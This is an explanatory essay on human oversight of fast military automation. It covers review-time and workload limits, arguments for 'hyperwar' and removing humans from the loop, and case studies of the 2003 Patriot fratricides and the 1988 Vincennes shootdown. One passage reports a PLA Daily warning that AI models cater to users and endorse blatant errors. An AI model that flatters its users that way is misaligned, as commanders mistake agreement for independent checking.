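# Human supervision of battlefield AI that works faster than its operators, and the quality of the interface between them

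## What a person needs to supervise a fast machine

Armed forces use software to spot incoming missiles, pick possible targets out of imagery and intercepted signals, and draft plans of attack. Some of this software controls a weapon directly, and some only gives advice. Either way, the person responsible knows what it is doing mostly through a screen, controls and alarms. Supervising it means watching its output, judging whether that output is right, and correcting or stopping the software in time. This has become harder as the software has become faster, because it can produce warnings, target lists and plans more quickly than anyone can check them.

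An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2017 survey that found 49 such systems, used mainly to protect ships, bases and territory from incoming projectiles. The survey also found 50 systems that recognise targets automatically but leave the decision to attack to a person. These are decision-support systems, a class that also includes software that gathers data or proposes plans but leaves the formal decision to a person.

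### The interface, the approval and the veto

The human-machine interface is the set of displays, controls and alerts through which a person sees what a system is doing and can direct or stop it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a typical exchange in which the operator enters a target's coordinates and the system returns its own coordinates and an estimate of the damage to whatever is nearby. To control the system, the operator must be able to observe its status, predict its behaviour and influence it. When the weapon is far away, the interface is the operator's only contact with it, so the operator does not know anything the display leaves out.

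Militaries distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. With a human on the loop, the weapon therefore fires even if the operator fails to respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by a broken radio link.

A veto is useful only if the operator is able to use it. According to the ICRC, that requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical control. The ICRC adds that this kind of supervision is "not a panacea". Requiring the operator's approval is safer, provided the operator really checks before approving. An operator who approves everything gives no more protection than one who never uses the veto. In *Whale Songs of Wars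 Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) argues that operators are moving from approving actions to holding a veto as AI gets faster and weapons more sophisticated.

Both arrangements are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Liu and Xu (2025) point out in *Human-controllable AI* that automation turns operators into supervisors and does not simply replace them. A gunner who tracks an aircraft by hand knows where it is, because following it is the task. A supervisor, however, may watch a quiet screen for five hours and then have seconds to work out what the machine has been doing and whether it has gone wrong.

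Puscas reports that people cannot hold their attention steady in a passive role, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to. The more dependable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and to be able to take over, a problem researchers call the automation conundrum. Skills also fade with disuse, so on the rare occasions when a very good system fails, the people who have to take over are out of practice.

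Operators can still leave some tasks to the machine. In studies of reconnaissance drones, which Puscas also describes, operators wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers removed the controls for these, which freed operators to focus on the purpose of the mission.

### Awareness, bias and trust

Situation awareness is what the supervisor has to rebuild in those few seconds. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, divides it into three levels:

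- **Perception.** A commander sees that four enemy aircraft have appeared, and where.
- **Comprehension.** The commander understands that they threaten the convoy the unit is there to protect.
- **Projection.** The commander anticipates that they will attack from the east within minutes, and can still do something about it.

A display can serve the first level well but the third badly. For example, a table of current positions, refreshed every second, shows where each aircraft is, but the commander has to work out where it is heading.

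Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Suppose software labels a truck as a rocket launcher while the drone video shows a water tanker. An analyst who goes with the label is showing automation bias, as is one who overlooks a real launcher in the next field because the software put no box around it. The ICRC names a related problem, the "moral buffer", in which operators come to feel that the machine is responsible for an attack.

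A supervisor needs calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. For example, an air-defence crew might have a classifier that is excellent at recognising ballistic missiles but poor at telling aircraft apart near a busy airport. With calibrated trust, the crew acts on missile warnings at once and double-checks aircraft identifications. Over-trust would lead the crew to fire in both cases and under-trust would lead it to hesitate in both, and either mistake can kill people.

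Calibration is even harder when software agrees with its user, because a commander may mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion. PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, has warned that AI models tend to cater to their users' preferences and will even endorse blatant errors, the South China Morning Post reported.

### Three ways supervision fails

A trained, alert and sensibly sceptical supervisor can still fail, for reasons that have little to do with character. Two quantities matter first. The review time, R, is how long a competent person needs to check one output well enough to catch a serious error. The decision window, W, is the time between the output and the last moment at which a human decision can still change the result. A check is possible only if

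R ≤ W

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds, and the crew must fire within 30 seconds to intercept it at a safe distance. If the crew needs 45 seconds to rule out a friendly aircraft, it cannot finish the check in time. More staff will not help unless they can split the check between them.

Supervision can also fail when every single window is generous, because the outputs arrive too fast. If A is the number of outputs arriving per hour, R is the review time in hours, and N is the number of reviewers, the team keeps up only if

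A × R ≤ N

If software nominates 40 targets an hour and each takes six minutes to check, the work fully occupies four reviewers. If the software improves and nominates 400 an hour, checking each one properly would take 40 reviewers. The original four would have only 36 seconds for each nomination.

If the four of them refused to hurry, they would check 40 nominations in an hour and leave 360, which is another nine hours of work. Or they could check one nomination in ten properly and approve the rest without a proper check. However they organise the work, they cannot properly check all 400 in an hour.

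Even the first case leaves no slack, because there is enough work to occupy all four reviewers full time. Nominations come in bursts, some take longer than six minutes to review, and reviewers need breaks, so a queue forms. A nomination that waits twenty minutes in the queue has twenty minutes less in which a decision can matter. A failure of the second inequality can therefore cause a failure of the first.

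When reviewers are overloaded, the effect depends on whether the system needs their approval to proceed. If it does, unchecked target nominations pile up and the unit misses targets, which puts pressure on the reviewers to approve faster. If the system proceeds unless someone vetoes, the nominations go ahead unchecked.

The third failure occurs when the display does not let a person detect the error, however long they look. It has no inequality because more time would not help. For example, a screen might show that a vehicle is sending no friendly identification signal, but not that the receiver covering that area has broken down. A reviewer could study the screen for an hour and still not know about the broken receiver. This failure is easy to overlook from outside because the reviewer may finish quickly, feel confident and meet every time limit.

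*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, says that error detection depends on three things: whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. It argues that oversight produces an illusion of control when people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. It also distinguishes real-time oversight from a slower kind that looks for patterns across many outputs. The slower kind might well expose the broken receiver, since an auditor would notice that a whole district had stopped sending friendly signals, but probably too late to save the first vehicle.

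Operators can sometimes make up for what a display lacks with knowledge from elsewhere. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. As Rodriguez recounts, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would not consist of five missiles. His inference came from an understanding of nuclear strategy, which is a good argument for having a person there. But a warning system designed to rely on such an inference would be a poor one, since the next officer may not think of it.

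Interface design affects all three failures, though unequally. Putting the evidence next to the recommendation shortens the review time. An abort control that still works after launch lengthens the window for intervening. Showing the state of the sensors can make an otherwise undetectable error obvious. But better design alone is unlikely to let four people handle 400 nominations an hour, because it would have to cut a six-minute check to 36 seconds without making it any less accurate.

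According to Puscas, many specialists in cognitive systems engineering doubt that good design can make the complexity of such systems manageable; they think it merely hides the complexity from users. If they are right, a simpler screen may shorten the operator's review only by leaving less to review, so that the operator has enough time but cannot detect errors in what the screen leaves out.

### The idea that combat will outrun thought

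Some military writers think these failures are the future of war in general. The best-known version of this view comes from China. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reported that some thinkers in the PLA expected a battlefield "singularity", a point beyond which the human mind could no longer keep pace with combat. Kania's source was a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the army's command college in Nanjing. The same month, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a match that greatly impressed Chinese strategists.

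In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre translates the central passage as saying that at that point people must "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines." In Kania's account, commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions.

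Kania found no consensus on this in the Chinese military, and thought its habit of centralising command could either encourage or discourage delegation to software. Commanders who distrust their subordinates might welcome software that bypasses those subordinates, or might be just as unwilling to delegate to it.

The official line since then has stressed human authority. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, found 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 that explicitly asserted the human commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. PLA Daily's coverage of AI also grew over those years, though somewhat less steeply. These counts measure what the army wants its officers to read, which may not be what it builds. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that PLA Daily favoured a model in which humans plan and AI executes, which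 could allow strikes that nobody had individually approved. Liu (2026) reported that in April 2026 PLA Daily called AI-driven warfare a "turning point", citing the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster.

The American counterpart is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, define it in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They describe two invented battles involving an American destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples the ship before the sailors in its combat centre can react. In the second, set in 2027, an AI system detects the opening cyberattack within microseconds, the captain releases a defensive swarm with a sweep of the hand,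 and the ship survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that nearly every step requiring a human decision had put the ship at risk. Allen and Husain assume that the defensive AI works perfectly.

Their underlying argument, which does not depend on the stories, is that people decide slowly and tire after a limited number of decisions, while software decides almost instantly and anyone can copy it onto cheap hardware. They conclude that the side with more autonomy gains a decisive edge in tactical combat, and that an opponent who keeps people in each decision loses. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the resulting pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "They have to go faster to keep up." A military that wants to keep people in the loop may still remove them if it fears that its rival will do so first.

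In terms of the two inequalities, the proposal removes the delay by abolishing the review, but does nothing about the errors the review was there to catch.

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre compared autonomous weapons with trading algorithms, which react in microseconds and have sent markets tumbling within minutes. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that suspend trading when a price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent. Two automated forces could react to each other and escalate into a "flash war" before anyone on either side understood why.

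Escalation may not require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed such weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania describes one way this could happen, in which commanders short of time defer more and more to the machine's judgement. It warns that without some means of halting escalation on all sides, a human in the loop may only delay it.

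The main reply to the competitive argument is that deciding faster than the enemy is not the same as winning. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that air power enthusiasts in the 1920s expected systematic bombing of industry to defeat an enemy, but assessments of the bombing of Germany concluded that it would not have succeeded without the ground campaign. On this view, efficient targeting may or may not contribute much to victory. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes war at machine speed as "just 10 years away, and it always will be," and argues that armed forces full of information systems have grown more frustrated in long wars.

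AI is now used in many stages of a real military campaign, but it is still unclear whether its speed wins wars. Scharre thinks a war wholly beyond human control is unlikely in the near or even the medium term.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. One objection is that one side cannot do this alone. Market circuit breakers work because an exchange can halt every trader at once, but nobody has that power over two opposing armies.

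How strong the objection is depends on who or what limits the time for review. When a missile is incoming, a crew that insists on a longer review may die during it. That is why ship and air defences already rely so heavily on automation, and why the competitive argument is most convincing there. With a list of bridges and fuel depots, the attacker mostly sets the pace because the targets will still be there tomorrow, so the enemy's speed is a weak excuse for giving each of them 36 seconds. The hard cases lie in between. For example, a mobile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes leaves time for a six-minute check, provided that somebody is free to start it at once.

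## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Army had sent the batteries to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave people very little time to decide, so the crews relied heavily on automation.

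### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics and shows a symbol for that class on the screens.

One of those characteristics is the response to an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The operators can also call up more data about an object, such as its speed, which helps them tell a jet from a ballistic missile.

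The next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode an operator is in the loop and must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only veto a launch. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where the crew can influence an engagement.

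One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for people to direct each step.

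Patriot crews in 2003 had at most a few minutes, and possibly only seconds, to shoot down an Iraqi missile, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

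The inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which the crew could not have seen on the screen:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. The cockpit did not warn of every such failure, and the airmen, who had checked their switches, did not know about it.
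- The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew quickly checked for a transponder reply. But no reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and nothing on the screen distinguished the two.

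The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which makes sense against a real missile.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar (Bertuccelli, 2004, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*). Nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. The public accounts give almost no detail of what the pilot's instruments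 showed or how long the pilot had to respond, so the event is weak evidence about interfaces.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. This prevented unwanted launches as long as the launchers stayed on standby, but returning one to "ready" would also let it fire at any target the software had selected.

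Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles.

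According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the display showed that several batteries were tracking the missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the crew's own battery. The agreement between radars must have looked like confirmation to the crew, but it was not independent evidence if the radars were interfering with one another.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources said that two missiles launched before anyone could open the flight data tab, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

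The interceptor's own seeker found White's aircraft where the ballistic missile should have been. The screens then showed the missile as destroyed, and the crew were euphoric. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

A second battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile on its display. This battery was further back and had more time. According to Riggs, its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. If that account is right, the interface gave crews a way to catch the error, but the first crew had too little time to use it. The evidence for this comparison is thin because the sources were anonymous and none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

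The next day the battery that had fired saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that military investigators found violations of launch procedures in the F/A-18 case, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement, a recommendation that Hawley considered hindsight bias. US Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It had also found no negligence in the Tornado case, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

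### A monitoring job that people do badly

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and operate.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes two main problems: designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, and the crews showed automation bias. The Army's board criticised the crews' training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army had also given Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

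Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After 2003 he concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode. He also doubted that any training would be adequate, because people are so poor at this kind of monitoring.

This diagnosis fits the two shootdowns better on training than on vigilance. Both crews saw the symbol on the screen and acted within the short time they had, but they did not understand well how the software could be wrong. Operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training, according to *Machine Failing*.

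False ballistic missile tracks were also a known problem. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a battalion's operations centre when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had almost fired on a Navy F-18. The same battalion later shot down White. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks on the equipment, so crews could not practise recognising them.

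### Causes outside the control station

Better crews might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Mode 4's failures explain the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the crew fired at a false missile track, which had no transponder to answer a query.

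Isolation also contributed to the shootdowns. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone", in the Defense Science Board's words. A better link would probably have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado. It might have helped the crew that shot down White less, because that crew's headquarters had the same false missile on its own screen.

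*Machine Failing* traces the accidents to the way the Army bought software. Raytheon and the Army fixed the requirements first and left operator feedback until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. The article quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already spent the money, and it fielded the interface anyway.

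Hawley also blames design decisions made years before the war, so the two explanations overlap, but they differ on how much expertise could have made up for the design. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That argument is persuasive for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, since a tactical director who understood what "ready" meant in automatic mode might not have given the order.

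### The case for automatic fire

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or casualties. The Board judged that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

Hawley agrees that many missiles arriving at once could overwhelm people who had to approve each launch.

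But Iraq fired only nine missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each missile. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 4,600 for a missile, it would have handled 99.98% of sorties correctly and still produced about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. A missile symbol would then have been wrong half the time. Training crews to trust the symbol was therefore much riskier in that airspace than it would have been during a heavy missile attack.

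The need for speed justifies an automatic mode, but not criteria so broad that they matched the Tornado, or a launcher command with two meanings.

Taking authority away from the crews also had a drawback. After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

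### What changed afterwards

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the battery from engaging until an operator explicitly consents. The Armed Forces Journal article explains that this has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Crews get a second look before firing and no longer need to keep launchers on standby to prevent unintended firing.

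The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, where operators now learn to question the computer's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still reassigned people before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, the Pentagon's testing director had also found that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The software tests are the best public evidence on whether the changes lasted, and they suggest that Weapon Safe and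 the new training did not solve the underlying problem.

We can learn less from recent combat. In August 2024 Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, according to a headline carried by DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026). In March 2026, during the war with Iran, "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. According to *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, although CENTCOM's wording suggests a ground battery.

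The Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that another US aircraft, not a ground battery, had targeted the American F-16 that went down on 4 December 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed* (2026) reported that this finding is preliminary and a full investigation is under way.

Air defences can also fail by missing a real threat. Early in the Iran war, a drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. A US official said an Army investigation had determined that the drone evaded the defences (MPR News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses*, 2026). That finding does not establish that a crew saw the drone and hesitated.

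## Warship crews and their displays on USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but it was climbing. The ship's computer had the correct altitude throughout, and people on board misread or misreported it. Their error differed from that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who accepted a wrong classification from their software.

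USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft and ships at once by radar and controls the ship's missiles. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge them. It recorded its tracks and many of the operators' actions on tape, which let investigators compare the recorded data, second by second, with what the crew remembered. That comparison is the core of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

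### Where the crew could find the altitude

The captain, Will Rogers, sat in the ship's combat information center in front of large screens, each 42 inches square. They showed the area from above, with a symbol for each aircraft or ship, a line for its direction and speed, and a short label that an operator could type in. They could not show altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft at a console and read its altitude off a small text display, which also listed its course, speed, range and bearing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with the next.

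Rogers did not normally read the text display, because he thought his operators were better at it. He relied on an air-warfare officer beside him, who also had to relay reports by radio to the regional commander. A second officer nominally coordinated the ship's air defence, but had learned the job only by doing it and acted largely as a console operator. The internal voice circuits they all used were so busy that it was hard to get a message across.

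### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Iranian military jets used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. American commanders had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, and Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Its radar picked up the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, heading for the ship.

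The officer responsible for identification checked the airline timetable at his console. About three minutes after take-off he reported an F-14, because he had briefly seen an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus never sent such a reply. Throughout the flight it transmitted a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

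The equipment that sent the IFF queries received replies from only one range at a time. That range did not follow the selected aircraft, so an operator had to move it by hand. When the identification supervisor selected the Airbus on the runway's edge, the equipment was set to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far.

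If so, the reply was genuine, but the supervisor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The main computer, which matched each reply to a particular track, never linked a Mode II code to the Airbus. But an operator typed "F-14" beside the Airbus's symbol on the large screen that everyone shared.

One officer objected when he saw the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Captain Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

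Rogers had permission to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles and ignored warnings. He held fire at that point because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one, and the turn threw books and loose equipment around the room.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, Rogers began to hear reports that it was descending. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, he decided to fire. The missiles hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship, about seven minutes after the radar had first detected it.

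The crew's memories differ greatly from the tapes. In the table below, the recalled altitudes at 25 and 10 miles come from one operator, and the one at 15 miles comes from another.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest point |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

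Some of these memories may have formed afterwards. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the Airbus 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. But several people heard reports of a descent before the launch, so hindsight cannot explain all of the error.

The ship's own radio warnings contradicted those reports. Over about three minutes, operators had broadcast altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet to the aircraft. These matched the computer's figures, and anyone comparing them would have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

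### Explanations for the descent

The descent reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own text display showed the correct altitude. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how this could happen. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who have settled on an interpretation unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking. He also thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak, and called out reports at every opportunity so the commanders would not forget the aircraft.

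Fogarty also considered a simpler error, that the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude or called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. The recorded figures make this plausible. As the Airbus came from 16 miles to 10, its altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so range in miles and altitude in thousands of feet were similar two-digit numbers. The coordinator reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile and remembered 10,000 feet at 10 miles, which is what someone who read the range as thousands of feet would have reported.

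A third explanation is that Rogers used an outdated track number for the Airbus. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he asked about track 4474, the number Vincennes had first given the plane. The computer had since changed the Airbus's number to 4131, the one used by a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. Rogers heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

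The tapes partly support this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the shootdown gave its target's speed as 445 knots, but the Airbus was flying at 383. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the same time, but that does not exclude confusion over the old number, 4474. The tapes cannot settle the matter because nobody could recover which aircraft the captain and the officers beside him had selected.

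These explanations are compatible. The error could have started when someone confused two numbers, and then gone unchecked because people expected an attack.

### How the reviewers divided the blame

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and recommended no discipline. After leaks from the inquiry, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed.

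General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wanted to censure the air-warfare officer, who had passed on the descent reports without looking at the text display in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed the censure, arguing that officers in combat cannot double-check everything their team tells them. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn.

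Crowe's defence is reasonable for the identification problem as a whole, because Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. But nobody checked the altitude on the text display, which would have taken a few seconds, so the defence is less convincing on that point.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether it would have changed anything. Crowe thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack from nine miles away, and this one was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The sequence of events somewhat supports Crist's view. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. It was still emitting none when he fired, but it was closer and had been reported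 to be descending.

David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, saw the same steady climb and lack of emissions and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not flying at his ship, which made a calm judgement easier. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did.

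In the crew's experience, an aircraft that needed a warning was almost always military. American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the previous month, and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week that July. Fogarty also thought that the pilot of flight 655 was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. His silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) similarly emphasised the tension in the area and the demands of the gunboat fight.

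Despite the praise of Aegis, some of the inquiry's recommendations concerned its design. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the room, wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays.

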